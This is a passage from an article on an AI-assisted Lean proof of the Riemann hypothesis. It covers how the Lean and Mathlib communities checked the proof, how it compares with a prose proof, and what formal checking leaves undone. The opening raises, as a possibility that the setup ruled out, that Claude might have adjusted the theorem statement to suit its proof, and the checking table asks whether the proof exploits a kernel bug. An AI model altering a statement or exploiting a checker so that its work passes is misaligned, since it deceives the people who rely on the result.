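The second condition excludes the "trivial" zeros. The third excludes the point 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics but has a value in Lean. Because the statement did not come with the code, readers did not have to wonder whether Claude had adjusted it to suit its proof.

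Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published the four questions described in the section on checking. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the volunteers' checks answered those same four questions.

| Buzzard's question | What people did in the first two days |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Read Mathlib's definitions by hand |
| Does the code compile? | Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it, then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon; a build in an isolated sandbox produced exactly the same exported proof |
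| Does it prove the stated theorem? | Two comparison tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement; the axiom report listed only the standard three |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Ran Lean's own checker and four other kernels, all of which accepted the proof |

One of those four was Breitner's newly created con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities as certifying on 21 November that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

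According to Maier, some long runs were still going the next morning, including the last stage of the official comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for. The communities' confidence was still reasonable, because the unfinished runs were mostly using other tools to repeat checks that the proof had already passed.

Someone has already combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The combined proof passed comparator in full. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. If one of them has been formalized in Lean, a short file can now remove that assumption. The theorem also implies OpenAI's result about zeros above 7/8, so that result now has a second proof.

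On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

The comparison is lopsided, because a reported problem may be repairable and the draft appeared a year earlier than planned. The episode also shows that AI can now make checking prose much faster. But a problem in a prose proof starts a discussion between its author and its readers that can take months, whereas everyone who ran the Lean code got the same answer.

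Such quick acceptance depends on how easily people can check the formal statement. Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean takes a few lines of definitions that people had already reviewed. If Alpöge had announced a proof of the Hodge conjecture instead, the same kernels could have accepted it just as fast, but experts would have had to spend weeks reading definitions before anyone knew what had been proved.

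### What a check leaves undone

Some people hope that Lean will free mathematicians from checking proofs, and it largely does for the steps of the argument. Sutherland, who compiled the Riemann proof, told *Scientific American* that the chance of "anything" being "fishy" was approximately zero, although nobody had read the proof's 17 million lines.

But readers still have to check the statement, and OpenAI's release shows how easily this check is left undone when there are hundreds of statements. A referee who checks a proof line by line also learns how it works and may notice that the method solves another problem. Fewer people will read proofs if nobody needs to check them for errors.

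Buzzard went further in his comment on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing that the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He is right about that theorem, since number theorists already had a proof they believed and understood. But the same tools can check results that people do doubt, and they are becoming faster and cheaper to use. Anthropic said in November that it could now formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days. Three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, an older result about sums of three primes, in three days.

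For the Riemann hypothesis, the lack of understanding is a more serious problem. When the proof came out, nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Torres says Terence Tao ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, an incomplete write-up for the Navier–Stokes equations second, and the Riemann proof last.

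A checked proof is a much better starting point for understanding than an unchecked one, because people can study it without worrying that an error may invalidate it. They can also let an AI rewrite it aggressively. If a rewrite breaks something, Lean reports the error, and if it compiles and passes the same checks, it still proves the theorem. But even Anthropic's shortened version of the Riemann proof has about 478,000 lines, so people still have a lot of work to do before they can teach it.

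An author who lets an agent do all the work of formalizing a theorem should expect to gain little understanding of it. Taylor thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard may give the deepest understanding of it, because the author has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. Taylor uses full autoformalization for a narrower purpose, to check quickly that a theorem is correct.

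A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new. Most of Gemini's correct answers to "open" Erdős problems turned out to have earlier solutions. Someone still has to search for earlier work, though a precise Lean statement can make that easier.

Prose is also needed to give credit for the ideas in a proof. The Riemann code has no comments, so readers can't learn from it whose ideas it uses. Alpöge's note gives some of this information. It traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous theorem about curves, and credits Claude with the decisive idea of how to adapt it. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. Mathematicians need both to learn from a theorem and build on it, although neither affects whether it is true.
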